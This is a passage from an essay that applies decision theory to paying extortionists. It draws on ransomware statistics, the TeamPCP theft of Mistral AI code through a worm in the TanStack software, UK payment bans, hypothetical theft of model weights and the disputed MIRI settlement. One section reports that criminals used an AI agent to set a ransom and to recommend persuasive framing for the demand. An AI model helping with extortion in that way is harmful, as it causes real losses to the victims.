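But the number of claimed attacks is a poor measure. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that the figure comes from eCrime.ch, and gangs often make such claims on websites where they name victims and leak their files. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* raises the possibility that more posts on these sites mean only that fewer victims are paying, so gangs have to carry out more of their threats. Attacks may also have become cheaper, which would make gangs willing to accept a lower chance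 of payment, and AI has reportedly made it easier for new groups to start.

### Whether payment buys silence

In February 2024, police acting against LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang, found stolen data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete. Lawyers and response firms had often advised payment because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. Coveware now regards that advice as a mistake, based on a promise nobody could check.

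In a second case, in June 2026, a gang called Icarus stole millions of records belonging to customers of the software supplier Klue, and someone reportedly paid it to delete them. A separate criminal group later turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data, so the victims still faced extortion. Even if Icarus had wanted to keep its promise, it might have been unable to, because others already had copies.

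SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's conclusion that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. LockBit broke its promise to delete the data, but a gang that keeps files doesn't necessarily publish them, and Coveware acknowledges that publication soon after payment had looked relatively unlikely. In the case of the stolen correspondence, payment is worthwhile in a single encounter if it lowers the chance of disclosure by more than five percentage points. Paying a gang that keeps the files but doesn't release them for three years may well meet that standard, especially if the secret will matter less by then.

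The main change is that the risk continues after payment, so an organisation that pays should include a possible second demand for the same files in its costs. If it expects one further demand of the same size, the price of silence is $100,000 rather than $50,000, and the break-even reduction in the chance of disclosure doubles to ten percentage points.

### Comparing payers with refusers

Neither Chainalysis's totals nor Coveware's payment rates show how often extortionists return to victims who paid, compared with similar victims who refused, which is the figure a board would most want. Coveware says that attackers often obtain the same customer data more than once in a year, but it attributes this to mass attacks on software suppliers. A company can be caught in several such attacks without anyone knowing or caring whether it paid last time.

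Even a direct comparison could mislead, because payers and refusers differ before they decide. Suppose 100 companies with poor security and 100 with good security receive a demand, and 60 of the first group pay but only 20 of the second, since companies with poor security often lack good backups too. The following year, attackers break into 40% of the companies with poor security and 10% of the others, whether or not they paid. The attackers would have broken into 26 of the 80 payers (about 33%) and 24 of the 120 refusers (20%), even though paying had no effect on the risk.

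Of the 80 payers, 26 (32.5%) suffer another attack, compared with 24 of the 120 refusers (20%). Payers seem over 60% more likely to be attacked again, although in this example paying has no effect. A researcher could correct for this by comparing only companies with similar security, but would also have to consider their size, insurance, industry and the sensitivity of what they lost.

Bias can also run the other way, because a company that pays quietly and never hears from the gang again may not appear in any database, while a refuser's name appears on the gang's website. A company that pays may also be frightened into spending heavily on security, which would make later attacks rarer and the payment look harmless. The ransomware figures are therefore good evidence that refusing has become normal, but poor evidence about whether it protects the organisation that refuses.

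### Two companies that refused in 2026

In May 2026 hackers used a stolen access token to download source code from Grafana Labs, which makes an open-source program for analysing and displaying data, and demanded money not to release it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Confirms Hackers Stole Source Code* reports that the company announced it would not pay, citing the FBI's published advice that payment does not guarantee the return of data and encourages other criminals.

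Someone who follows CDT could accept both of these reasons, since the first is about whether this extortionist will keep his word and the second is about what later extortionists will learn. Grafana Labs was also in a good position to refuse. It had found no evidence that the hackers had reached customer data, and a company that develops open-source software presumably has less to lose than most from the release of code.

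GMO Internet Group, a Japanese internet company, runs a virtual desktop service that currency traders use. In October 2026 hackers broke into it and carried out unauthorised transactions on some accounts. They emailed GMO on October 21 asking for about $50 million. By the deadline on October 27 the demand was $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom*, though other reports still gave the larger figure. GMO refused, and the hackers published what they said was customer data and threatened to release more every day at noon. The next day GMO said the hackers' web address had stopped working, but warned that others might replace it.

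UA.News' *Hackers claim to have published GMO client data after ransom refusal* reports that GMO said it refused because payment would not guarantee the deletion of the data or prevent its misuse. That reason does not depend on refusal deterring anyone. GMO accepted some of the cost of its decision by promising to compensate customers for their losses and to pay each user ¥5,000 (about $31). But one customer who had lost more than $11,000 also feared that the hackers would send her browsing history to her relatives.

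If the demand fell from $50 million to $1 million, the hackers had either badly misjudged what GMO would pay or started high to bargain. Either way, a first demand is a poor guide to the eventual price. The lower demand is harder to refuse under FDT's rule, because paying would lose a fiftieth as much while the customers' data is just as sensitive. A board that resolves to refuse after seeing the opening figure should ask whether it would also refuse a demand for 2% of that amount.

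### An AI agent that sets the price

Extortionists may be getting better at judging how much their victims can pay. In November 2026 Israel National News described a case that researchers at Gambit Security had uncovered. Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company and gave them to an AI agent, which estimated from the company's finances that it could afford about $500,000. The agent helped write a demand for that sum.

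The company's representative replied that his manager would never approve so much and that, according to experts, such attacks typically cost between $60,000 and $80,000. The hackers passed this reply to the agent, which took it as a sign that the company was willing to negotiate and recommended presenting the ransom as insurance against a leak rather than as a penalty.

Victims use similar tools. The negotiating firm Surefire Cyber trained one on 15,000 messages from nearly 1,000 negotiations, according to the Greek business site ot.gr, citing a Bloomberg report. Surefire's negotiator used it to help a Montreal retailer with enough cash for about three weeks. He posed as one of the retailer's IT staff and urged the gang, Qilin, to read the accounts it had stolen, which he said showed no profit for two years. The retailer paid $175,000. Surefire's clients who paid in the first nine months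 of 2026 paid 15% less on average than those who paid in the same months of 2025, though the firm says other factors may have contributed. It won't disclose how much its negotiators usually reduce a demand, because gangs would then ask for more.

This looks like progress towards the accurate predictors in FDT's examples, but the argument for refusing needs a prediction that depends on whether the company would refuse and that is made before the threat. In the Israeli case, the agent's estimate of how much the company *could* pay would have been the same for a company determined to refuse. The agent's reading of the counter-offer did depend on the company's reasoning, but it came after the threat.

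The timing of a prediction matters because the extortionist spends most of his money and effort before he makes the demand. Once he has the files, sending another email takes almost no effort. Even if an AI agent predicted a 95% chance that the company would refuse, he would still do better to ask. A prediction can protect a company that would refuse only if the extortionist makes it before the break-in, or if he has something to lose by threatening a company that won't pay.

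The payment rates suggest that few extortionists do this kind of screening well. If 15% of Coveware's clients in cases of pure data theft pay, 85% of the threats in those cases went to organisations that refused. Let *s* be the share of comparable organisations that would refuse, and let *r* and *p* again be the chances that a refuser and a payer receive a threat. Then

(*s* × *r*) / ((1 − *s*) × *p*) = 85 / 15.

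In the $50,000 case, FDT recommends refusing only if *r* / *p* is below one tenth. Here that would require *s* to be above 98%, so nearly every comparable organisation would have to be a refuser. If *s* is 85%, then *r* equals *p* and refusers get no protection from their policy. Coveware's clients are not typical of all victims, and some who refused might have paid a smaller sum, so this calculation is rough. But it suggests that most extortionists who steal data behave very differently from the blackmailer who never writes to a refuser.

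Better estimates of ability to pay could strengthen the case for refusing in another way. Suppose an extortionist uses an AI agent to work out that refusal would cost the organisation $500,000 on average, and so demands $450,000 instead of $50,000. A board that follows CDT and considers only this encounter still pays, because paying saves $50,000. But the break-even value of *r* / *p* rises from 10% to 90%, so an FDT agent should refuse if doing so prevents more than 10% of threats. The reputation argument changes just as much, because refusing is worthwhile if it prevents a single later payment of $450,000.

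An FDT agent would also consider how its policy affects the size of the demand. A careful extortionist who can discover the most a board will pay will ask for about that much, so a board with a limit of $50,000 will receive a smaller demand than one with a limit of $450,000. This gives the board a reason to set a low ceiling even when refusing every demand would do too much damage. With a ceiling of $50,000, it must be prepared to accept the damage if somebody asks for $60,000.

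It is unclear whether extortionists are becoming more selective overall. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) argues that falling profits are pushing gangs to choose victims more carefully and spend more on reaching them. One gang, Silent Ransom, has concentrated on insurers and law firms, and its members have walked into law offices pretending to be IT staff. A reputation for refusing is more likely to deter attacks like these, because they are expensive and risky. But Chainalysis still describes attackers as highly opportunistic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. AI could make extortionists more or less selective, because it makes it cheaper both to study a victim and to attack everybody.

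### Laws that commit the victim

A board that can't trust itself to refuse might be better off if the law forbade it to pay. A payment ban is a precommitment that someone else imposes. An extortionist also has much less need to predict what the directors will do, since he can look up the law. Because the ban applies to many organisations at once, it avoids the problem of each preferring that the others refuse.

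The ban works on a board that follows CDT only if the penalty is large enough. Let *F* be the fine and *e* the chance that the authorities find out about the payment. The board then refuses if

*M* + *e* × *F* > *c* × *D*.

In the $50,000 case, *e* × *F* must exceed $450,000, so with an even chance of discovery the fine has to be more than $900,000. If a hospital can't read its patients' records, the damage may be so great that no plausible fine would deter it from paying, and few people would want one to.

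On December 3, 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law and will go into the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain enforcement. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban would cover demands over stolen data alone and that offenders could face fines.

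Other private organisations would remain free to pay. CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* explains that medium and large companies would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid. A proposal from July 2025 would have required businesses outside the ban to notify the government *before* paying, but the December announcement doesn't mention this requirement. A private AI laboratory in Britain would therefore probably face no ban, only a duty to report if it is large enough.

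A commitment deters only those who believe it will be kept. Earlier in 2026, Computer Weekly's opinion article *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* took the ban's absence from the King's Speech as a sign that it had lost momentum. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, had also spoken of exemptions for national security, according to Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. An exemption may be sensible, but extortionists can learn from it which victims the government might still let pay, and this gives them a reason to look for victims whose systems are too important to leave broken.

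Participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that a ban would greatly reduce attacks. They argued, according to Help Net Security, that most attackers do not single out Britain, which probably has under 10% of the world's victims. An attacker who scans the whole internet for a particular flaw may not know which country he has broken into until afterwards, and by then he may as well send the demand. If he does consider the law, he may switch to private companies, as Argentine kidnappers once did.

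Bans have been tried elsewhere, but they provide little evidence about ransomware. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransoms for kidnap victims for a time, with little apparent effect according to Jenkins, who also warns that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn desperate families into criminals. North Carolina and Florida have barred public bodies from paying ransomware gangs since 2022, as IT-Administrator's *UK* notes. Australia has required companies to report payments since May 2025 but does not forbid them.

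Sanctions make some payments illegal even where there is no general ban. US law forbids payments to people and groups on the Treasury's sanctions list, and the Treasury can penalise a payer who did not know the recipient was on it. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. These rules give a board a strong reason to take legal advice before it pays anyone. They are a weaker precommitment than a ban because they depend on who the extortionist is, and he can make a payment look lawful by hiding his identity.

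## The $25,000 demand on Mistral AI

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP advertised internal code it had stolen from Mistral AI, a French AI developer, for $25,000 and invited Mistral to buy it. Grafana Labs and GMO announced that they would not pay their extortionists, whereas Mistral confirmed a break-in without mentioning payment in its security advisory or in the statements that journalists quoted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it paid, refused or ignored the offer. But because the terms were public, we can still work out when accepting them would have made sense.

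### How TeamPCP got the files

TeamPCP started with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Programmers download it more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group hid a worm, a program that spreads by itself, in the software. The worm stole passwords and access keys from programmers who installed it, then used them to copy itself into other projects. One of the affected devices belonged to a Mistral developer.

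On the night of May 11 the worm published infected versions of the packages that Mistral's customers use to connect to its models. Mistral removed them early the next morning and described the incident in advisory MAI-2026-002, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The JavaScript versions did nothing, because they relied on a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux computers that ran it. Mistral closed its investigation on May 14 and reported no impact on its global infrastructure.

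The advisory covers only these packages and doesn't mention stolen repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its history. A Mistral spokesperson told the press that the attackers had compromised a code-management system on May 12 but had reached only non-critical repositories, according to the French technology site Clubic. The company also said that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were safe.

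TeamPCP made its haul sound more valuable, claiming to have about 450 repositories, 5 GB in all, with code for training, fine-tuning and running models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* listed 24 of the repository names. One of them, "pfizer-rfp-2025", looks like paperwork for a tender involving the drug company Pfizer. Mistral's spokesperson said the group also supplied an extract of code for managing customers and billing. Both accounts could be true, although TeamPCP had reason to exaggerate and Mistral had reason to play down the theft. Billing code can be private and embarrassing without being central to a company's models.

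The group said it would sell to one buyer only and was open to offers. If nobody bought the files within a week, it would publish them free on hacking forums. If Mistral paid, it would delete them, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ*. The deadline fell around May 19 or 20.

### The September listing

On September 16 someone using the name "mrwho" posted an offer to sell what was supposedly Mistral's source code. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, dates the post to September 17 and reports that Mistral denied any intrusion. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, notes that at least four repository names matched the May list and that the seller had shown no files dated after May.

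The matching names prove little by themselves, because anyone could have copied them from the coverage in May. The dates are better evidence, since a thief with recent files would normally show them. Most likely the seller had some of the May files or was pretending to have them.

Three weeks earlier, Australian police had arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP and seized a large amount of data, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). If the files on sale in September were genuine, the police had missed at least one copy. The seller could have been another member, a customer from May or somebody who had found a copy elsewhere. None of this shows what Mistral did in May, because copies would be expected to survive a refusal and could easily have survived a payment too.

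### What the money could buy

Leave aside for now what later extortionists might learn. Let *d* be the chance that paying prevents a disclosure that would otherwise happen, and *D* the cost of that disclosure. Paying is then worthwhile if

*d* × *D* > $25,000.

| Chance that payment prevents disclosure | Disclosure must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2,500,000 |
| 10% | $250,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 |
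| 50% | $50,000 |

Payment prevents disclosure only if the files would otherwise have come out, the group keeps its word and nobody else has a copy. If the chances of these three conditions are 80%, 50% and 25%, *d* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%.

Mistral could hardly have checked whether TeamPCP had kept its word, because a file doesn't show how many copies of it exist. If the group had filmed itself wiping a hard drive, the video would have proved only that one copy was gone. A company whose files a gang has encrypted can ask the gang to unlock a few of them before it pays, but no such sample could have shown Mistral that no copies remained outside the company.

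The group would also have had little reason to delete the files, since it could have taken Mistral's money and quietly sold them to somebody else. Even if its promise to delete them had been sincere, other criminals might have had copies. TeamPCP worked with other criminals, according to HSToday's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks Impacting Widely Used Software Tools*, and MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues hackers' methods, records that TeamPCP had announced partnerships with ransomware groups.

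In theory, Mistral could have offered instalments, such as $500 a month for as long as the files stayed private. TeamPCP would then have had a continuing reason not to release them. But Mistral would have been paying indefinitely, and if the files did appear, it might not have known whether TeamPCP or somebody else had released them.

The value of *D* should include only the harm that disclosure adds to the theft. Mistral had to replace any passwords in the stolen code whether or not it paid, because the thieves already had them. The remaining harm would come from people who had not yet seen the code, such as criminals searching it for flaws or clients annoyed to find their projects in it. If the repositories were as unimportant as Mistral said, this harm may well have been less than $250,000. But investors valued the company at €12 billion in September 2025, according to The Star's *Mistral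 developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), and a company of that size could lose more than $250,000 from one cancelled contract.

Reputation makes paying less attractive. Suppose disclosure would cost $1,000,000 and *d* is 10%. Paying $25,000 then prevents $100,000 of harm on average, so refusing loses $75,000. To make up for this, refusal would have to prevent three later payments of $25,000, or one of $75,000. A larger demand is easy to imagine, since extortionists who learned that a €12 billion company had paid would probably ask for more next time.

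### What TeamPCP could have predicted

An FDT agent would also ask whether a policy of refusing to pay would have prevented the threat. Such a policy probably would not have prevented the initial infection, because the worm infected anyone who installed a compromised package, whether or not they would pay an extortionist. It spread through hundreds of packages and also reached the systems of two OpenAI employees, as CNews reports.

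People at TeamPCP then chose to copy Mistral's repositories. They told the site French Breaches, which Clubic quotes, that they had to hurry before Mistral noticed and cancelled the stolen keys. So they are unlikely to have studied how Mistral's directors would respond to a demand, but they may have had a vague idea that somebody would pay, and perhaps that Mistral would.

Even a weak link of this kind could matter, because paying is so unreliable here. Suppose again that disclosure costs $1,000,000, that it follows 80% of refusals, and that paying cuts this to 70%. Each theft then costs a refuser an average of 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and a payer $25,000 + 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $725,000, which is 91% as much. An FDT agent should therefore refuse if doing so prevents more than about 9% of such thefts. In the case of the stolen correspondence, where payment guaranteed silence, refusal had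 to prevent more than 90% of threats. If the worm and the rush to copy files left no room for prediction, refusing would prevent no thefts, and the FDT agent would pay in this example.

TeamPCP made the demand later, when it knew whose files it had. It may have invited Mistral to buy them because it thought an embarrassed company might pay. If it had been certain that Mistral would refuse, it could have left out the invitation and still advertised the files to everybody else. Preventing the invitation is worth nothing to Mistral if the files go on sale anyway, so an FDT agent would give no weight to a prediction that affected only the invitation.

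About a week later, TeamPCP did something similar to GitHub, which stores programmers' code. Jacobs reports in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* that the group offered GitHub's internal repositories for sale and said it was not seeking a direct ransom, so its plan apparently did not depend on GitHub's willingness to pay.

### When somebody else might buy

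TeamPCP would earn money by selling the files to a third party but nothing by publishing them free. If a buyer is waiting, TeamPCP will sell the files regardless of what Mistral says, so telling Mistral about the sale is, in Schelling's terms, closer to a warning than a threat.

The buyer also makes refusers worth robbing. Let *w* again be the chance that the target pays the sum demanded, *M*. If it doesn't, let *q* be the chance that an outsider buys the files, at a price *B*. A thief who expects the theft and sale to cost him *K* goes ahead if

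*w* × *M* + (1 − *w*) × *q* × *B* > *K*.

If a company never pays and nobody else will buy its files, they are worth nothing to a thief. If he has a 30% chance of selling them elsewhere for $25,000, they are worth $7,500. Files from a company certain to pay $25,000 are worth $25,000, so a reputation for refusing deters only thieves whose costs are between $7,500 and $25,000. TeamPCP's worm had already collected the keys it needed, so copying another company's repositories probably cost TeamPCP much less than $7,500.

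A company that wants to suppress its files also has to outbid everyone else. If an outsider offers $40,000, Mistral can't expect to settle for $25,000. The seller can exploit this by inventing a rival bidder, since Mistral couldn't check whether the bidder was real.

TeamPCP probably had few keen outside buyers. Anyone who only wanted to read the code could wait a week and get it free. The deadline put pressure mainly on Mistral and on anyone who wanted to be the sole owner, but TeamPCP couldn't prove to either that it had kept no copy. The low, negotiable price also suggests weak demand. Hackread reports that TeamPCP asked $95,000 for the GitHub code, but an asking price doesn't show that anybody paid.

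If demand from other buyers was weak, Mistral's likely response mattered more to the group's profits, which strengthened the reputation argument for refusing. But copying the files took so little effort that even a small chance of selling them to someone else might have justified it.

### If the thieves had taken model weights

TeamPCP advertised code, and 5 GB is too little to hold the weights of a large model, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to train away its safeguards. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, so an extortionist could hardly threaten to release those.

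Suppose the thieves had instead taken the weights of a closed model that could help people make weapons, or research that could do the same. Disclosure would then mostly harm people with no connection to the company. Let *H* be the harm to them in dollars. If disclosure would cost the company $100,000 and *d* is 10%, paying saves the company only $10,000 on average, and a board that considers only that saving will refuse a demand for $25,000. If *H* is $100 million, paying also saves other people an average of $10 million, and refusing in order to save the company money looks indefensible.

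But a payment may encourage other people to steal similar material, from this laboratory or another. Let *n* be the average number of extra thefts that one payment causes, and *u* the chance that each of them ends in disclosure. If *H* is so large that the ransom and the company's own losses hardly matter, the board should pay only if

*d* × *H* > *n* × *u* × *H*,

or simply *d* > *n* × *u*.

If later thefts would be about as harmful as the first, the size of the harm cancels out, although it seemed to be the strongest reason for paying. With *d* at 10% and *u* at 80%, paying does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than one extra theft for every eight payments. A laboratory would have more reason to pay if its stolen research was unusually dangerous, and less if paying might lead to worse thefts.

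Outside buyers complicate the comparison because a government or a rival company might pay far more than $25,000 for the weights of a leading model. The thief would have a strong reason to keep a copy and sell it after the laboratory had paid, which lowers *d*. But thieves would want such weights whether or not laboratories paid ransoms, so one payment might encourage few extra thefts, which lowers *n*. If a single malicious reader could use the stolen research, preventing a public leak may achieve very little when the thief has already sold a copy privately.

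The laboratory can also reduce *H* directly by warning the government and the people most at risk. They may be able to prepare in ways that help however many copies exist. A board that pays in secret may be tempted to delay the warning, especially if it believes the thieves have deleted the files. It would do better to assume a copy survives.

Paying could harm other organisations even when the stolen files are ordinary code. TeamPCP's campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations, and Help Net Security reports estimates of clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If $25,000 helped the group do even a thousandth as much damage again, other organisations would lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is more than the $75,000 Mistral would save on average by paying in the example where disclosure costs it $1,000,000.

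## The dispute over whether MIRI paid

Critics say that MIRI paid a former employee who had made accusations against it on a website. Even the nature of the demand is unclear, whereas in Mistral's case TeamPCP advertised its price and the only open question is how Mistral responded. Almost all the evidence about MIRI, for and against, is second-hand testimony in forum discussions. MIRI does not appear to have said publicly whether it paid, and no established news organisation appears to have confirmed a payment.

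### The conflicting accounts

The forum commenter who complained in June 2021 that MIRI had failed to act on its own beliefs treated the payment as a fact. The commenter relied on an open letter by critics of MIRI and on a few people involved, whom the commenter knew and trusted not to lie. The commenter also said that some donors were so upset to learn of the payment that they staged a protest. Such a protest would show that the donors believed MIRI had paid, but the commenter named no sum and did not claim to have seen an agreement.

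At least one critic, a former protester against MIRI, now disagrees with some of what they had said about it. A commenter on their *Re-introduction of a rationalist dragon and clarifications* quotes them saying so and objects that they did not also apologise. The quote does not identify which statements they now reject, so these may not include any about the payment.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave a different account in a later discussion. His account is also second-hand, based on talking to people. He thought the trouble began when the former employee asked for the job back and MIRI declined. The threat of a lawsuit then probably cost the former employee a lot in legal fees, and the two sides settled with a confidentiality agreement, which Habryka considers a mistake by MIRI. As far as he could tell, MIRI did not pay the former employee off, and he was "quite confident" that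 this person did not end up with more money than at the start. He also said that the most serious accusations on the website were made up, though not every sentence there was false.

Another participant suggested that MIRI might have paid the former employee or the lawyers something, but less than the former employee had spent, so the former employee had received money without ending up richer. People who knew the facts might then disagree only about whether to call this a payout. Habryka replied that he didn't know. He had also heard rumours that the former employee wanted MIRI to return some earlier donations, which would make it even less clear what counted as a payout.

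A commenter on another forum wrote that MIRI spent 2014 and 2015 fighting and eventually settling with a former employee, and that its legal expenses in those years came to about $250,000. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its tax filings for both years, so anyone can check the total. But even an accurate total would not show how much, if anything, the former employee received, because MIRI also had to pay its own lawyers.

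The accounts agree that there was some kind of settlement, which makes one likely, although people repeating the same rumour would also agree. Habryka's account of whether MIRI paid deserves somewhat more weight than the 2021 commenter's, because he says he asked people at MIRI and he admits what he doesn't know. But those people had a stake in the answer, and a confidentiality agreement may have limited what they could tell him. MIRI's silence is weak evidence either way, since such agreements often forbid the parties even to mention that they exist.

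Outsiders therefore don't know whether either side paid the other, or how much. They also don't know what the former employee demanded, whether the settlement dealt with the website, or who threatened to sue whom. If MIRI threatened to sue, the former employee may have settled to avoid a lawsuit.

### Alice's loss and Bob's profit

If MIRI did pay something, the next question is whether a payment smaller than the extortionist's costs encourages anyone to attempt extortion. Habryka thinks the answer depends on the net payout, which is the amount the extortionist receives (the gross payout) minus the cost of the extortion.

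The extortionist's condition for making a threat, *w* × *M* > *K*, supports this view up to a point. If the sum paid (*M*) is smaller than the cost of the threat (*K*), the extortionist loses money even when payment is certain, so anyone who foresaw this would not make the threat.

An extortionist may still accept such a payment, having already borne most of the costs by then. Someone who has spent $70,000 on a campaign and is offered $50,000 loses $20,000 by accepting and $70,000 by refusing. Accepting shows only that the campaign went worse than planned, not that the extortionist expected a loss at the outset.

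A critic of Habryka's view answered with an example. Alice blackmails someone and gets $1,000,000, but spends $1,500,000 on lawyers, so she loses $500,000. Bob hears that this target pays and finds a better lawyer, who works for half of whatever they extract. The target pays another $1,000,000, and Bob and his lawyer get $500,000 each. Alice's loss did not protect the target, because Bob could learn from her mistakes.

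In terms of the formula, Bob learns about *w*, the chance that the target will pay, from Alice's payment, but his decision depends on his own *K*. The example works only if Bob's campaign costs much less than Alice's. Sharing the proceeds only shifts the cost of the legal work to the lawyer, who would not do $1,500,000 worth of work for $500,000. Bob and his lawyer together come out ahead only if they can do the work for less than $1,000,000, when it cost Alice $1,500,000. That seems plausible if Alice wasted money, but less so if her campaign was expensive because the target fought hard, since it could fight Bob too.

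Another participant wrote a dialogue in which Norsemen besieging a town offer to leave for two thirds of the gold in its treasury. One of the defenders wants to accept, because the siege has already cost the Norsemen more than the gold is worth and the town will starve if it misses the harvest. A second defender replies that the Norsemen care about more than profit. Their chief wants to avenge his brother, and most of the warriors don't know or care what the siege cost and will see only that the town paid.

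The net view has two weaknesses, according to the dialogue. Later extortionists may hear about a payment but not what it cost to obtain, especially after a confidential settlement. A person with a grudge may also count the target's submission as part of the reward. If being able to say "they paid me" is worth $30,000 to such a person, a $50,000 payment is worth $80,000 to them, which makes a $70,000 campaign worthwhile.

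### Paying less than the threat cost

Habryka replied that a target can allow for extortionists who cut their costs. His own policy is to make sure the other side loses more than it gains, and he said that people at MIRI had told him, with some confidence, that they had done the same. The target roughly estimates how much the other side stands to gain, then does what would cancel that gain. It might tell the extortionist's acquaintances about the blackmail, or threaten a legal battle in which it is willing to lose money to leave the other side with a loss.

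His critic objected that a target usually can't know what the other side is spending. The extortionist's lawyers may be working for a share of the proceeds, so fighting them for another six months would cost the extortionist nothing in fees. The damage done by talking to someone's friends is also hard to estimate in dollars. And if the target pays some people and refuses others, outsiders may simply conclude that it sometimes pays. Habryka answered that a target can use a conservative estimate when it doesn't know the costs.

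The estimate has to be very conservative, because extortionists know their own costs and decide accordingly. Suppose that a third of potential extortionists would have to spend $20,000, a third $60,000 and a third $100,000. A payment of $50,000 is $10,000 less than the average cost, but once the target's policy is known, only those with costs of $20,000 will threaten it, and each will make $30,000. To be sure that nobody profits, the target must pay less than the cheapest campaign would cost.

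Adding to the extortionist's costs works better, if the target can do it. In the case of the stolen correspondence, suppose the organisation can add $40,000 to any extortionist's costs by spending $30,000 on lawyers. Even the cheapest campaign then costs $60,000, so no extortionist would profit from a payment of $50,000. The organisation loses $80,000, $30,000 more than if it had paid at once. It recovers the extra $30,000 if the policy prevents a single later payment of $50,000, whereas outright refusal has to prevent nine such payments to recover its extra loss.

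This makes Habryka's policy more attractive than his critic allows, at least in theory. The policy depends on the extortionist not publishing the files in anger during the legal battle, and on later extortionists knowing how badly the first one did. If MIRI followed such a policy and then signed a confidentiality agreement, it gave up much of the benefit, because it could no longer tell anyone what the extortionist had lost.

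### Two disputes at once

One participant, who also had only second-hand information and called it unreliable, said that a dispute over the former employee's contract and a demand connected with the accusations were going on at the same time. The lawyers would have dealt only with the contract. Any settlement would nominally have been for dropping the employment claims, and lawyers on both sides would have based the amount on the estimated cost of further litigation.

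The critic concluded that the blackmail itself had cost nothing, since the legal fees belonged to the employment dispute, and that this made the incentive worse. The participant disagreed. Finding the true cost requires comparing what happened with what the former employee would have got from the employment dispute alone.

That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to add a threat to a legal claim, but it can count against MIRI as well as for it. In the following invented example, the employment claim is weak.

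| | Employment claim alone | Claim and threat together |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement received | $0 | $50,000 |
| Legal and other costs | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Final result | −$40,000 | −$10,000 |

The claimant ends up with less money than at the start, just as Habryka says the former employee did. Yet the threat made a profit of $30,000, because it brought in an extra $50,000 and added $20,000 in costs. With a strong claim, comparing the claimant's money before and after can instead make a losing threat look profitable. Someone who could have cleared $50,000 from the claim alone, but clears only $10,000 because the threat angered the employer, is richer than before even though the threat lost them $40,000.

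The overlap also matters legally. The participant said that under US law it is blackmail to ask for money in return for not publishing an accusation of a crime, but not to ask for money in return for not suing over an unfair dismissal. This is roughly right, though it depends on which law applies.

The US Code's *Sec. 873* (2022) makes it a federal offence to demand or receive something valuable under a threat of informing against a violation of federal law, or in return for not informing. The maximum prison sentence is one year. The offence does not cover threats to reveal an embarrassing secret or a violation of state law only. The section sets no penalty for the person who pays. Prosecutors seem to use it seldom. TRAC's *Sec. 873. Blackmail*, a page of federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions in the 2026 financial year.

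California, where MIRI is based, has a much broader law. It defines extortion as obtaining property from someone, with their consent, by the wrongful use of force or fear. The fear can come from a threat to accuse the target of a crime or to expose a disgrace or a secret. Sending a threatening letter for this purpose carries the same punishment as getting the money.

The leading case on settlement demands is the California Supreme Court's *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006). A lawyer wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley on behalf of a client with a claim against him. The lawyer called the letter a settlement offer and said that, without payment, he would sue, send press releases about the client's accusation to news organisations around the world, and pass any evidence of immigration or tax offences to the authorities. He later said it would take "seven figures", of which he was to receive 40%. Flatley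 did not pay. His own lawyer went to the FBI, and Flatley sued the lawyer who had written the letter.

The court held that the letter and the calls that followed were extortion as a matter of law, whether or not Flatley had done what the letter accused him of. Earlier California decisions had also established that a person can commit extortion even when collecting a real debt. So MIRI's critics cannot show that a demand was extortion by showing that the accusations were false, nor can its defenders show that it was an ordinary settlement by pointing to a genuine employment claim. The case also bears on Bob's chances of finding a lawyer, because the prospect of a 40% share was evidently enough for the lawyer in this case to risk committing a crime.

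The California Court of Appeal considered a dispute closer to MIRI's in *Falcon Brands, Inc. v. Mousavi & Lee, LLP* (2022). A cannabis company had dismissed a worker, whose lawyer asked for employment records and later demanded $490,000 for unpaid wages, commissions and expenses. The demand letter also listed eleven allegedly illegal acts by the company. Three days later, the lawyer wrote that she had told the company's merger partner about the wage claim but not the other matters, and that she planned to send the partner her letters the following Tuesday.

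The judges considered the first letter innocent and thought the demand letter might have been acceptable on its own. The message about Tuesday was unacceptable because it implied that the company could keep the alleged crimes from its partner by settling first, and those crimes had nothing to do with the worker's pay. The threat mattered whether or not she carried it out. She did send the letters, but the court left that disclosure protected because she had made it in connection with a planned lawsuit.

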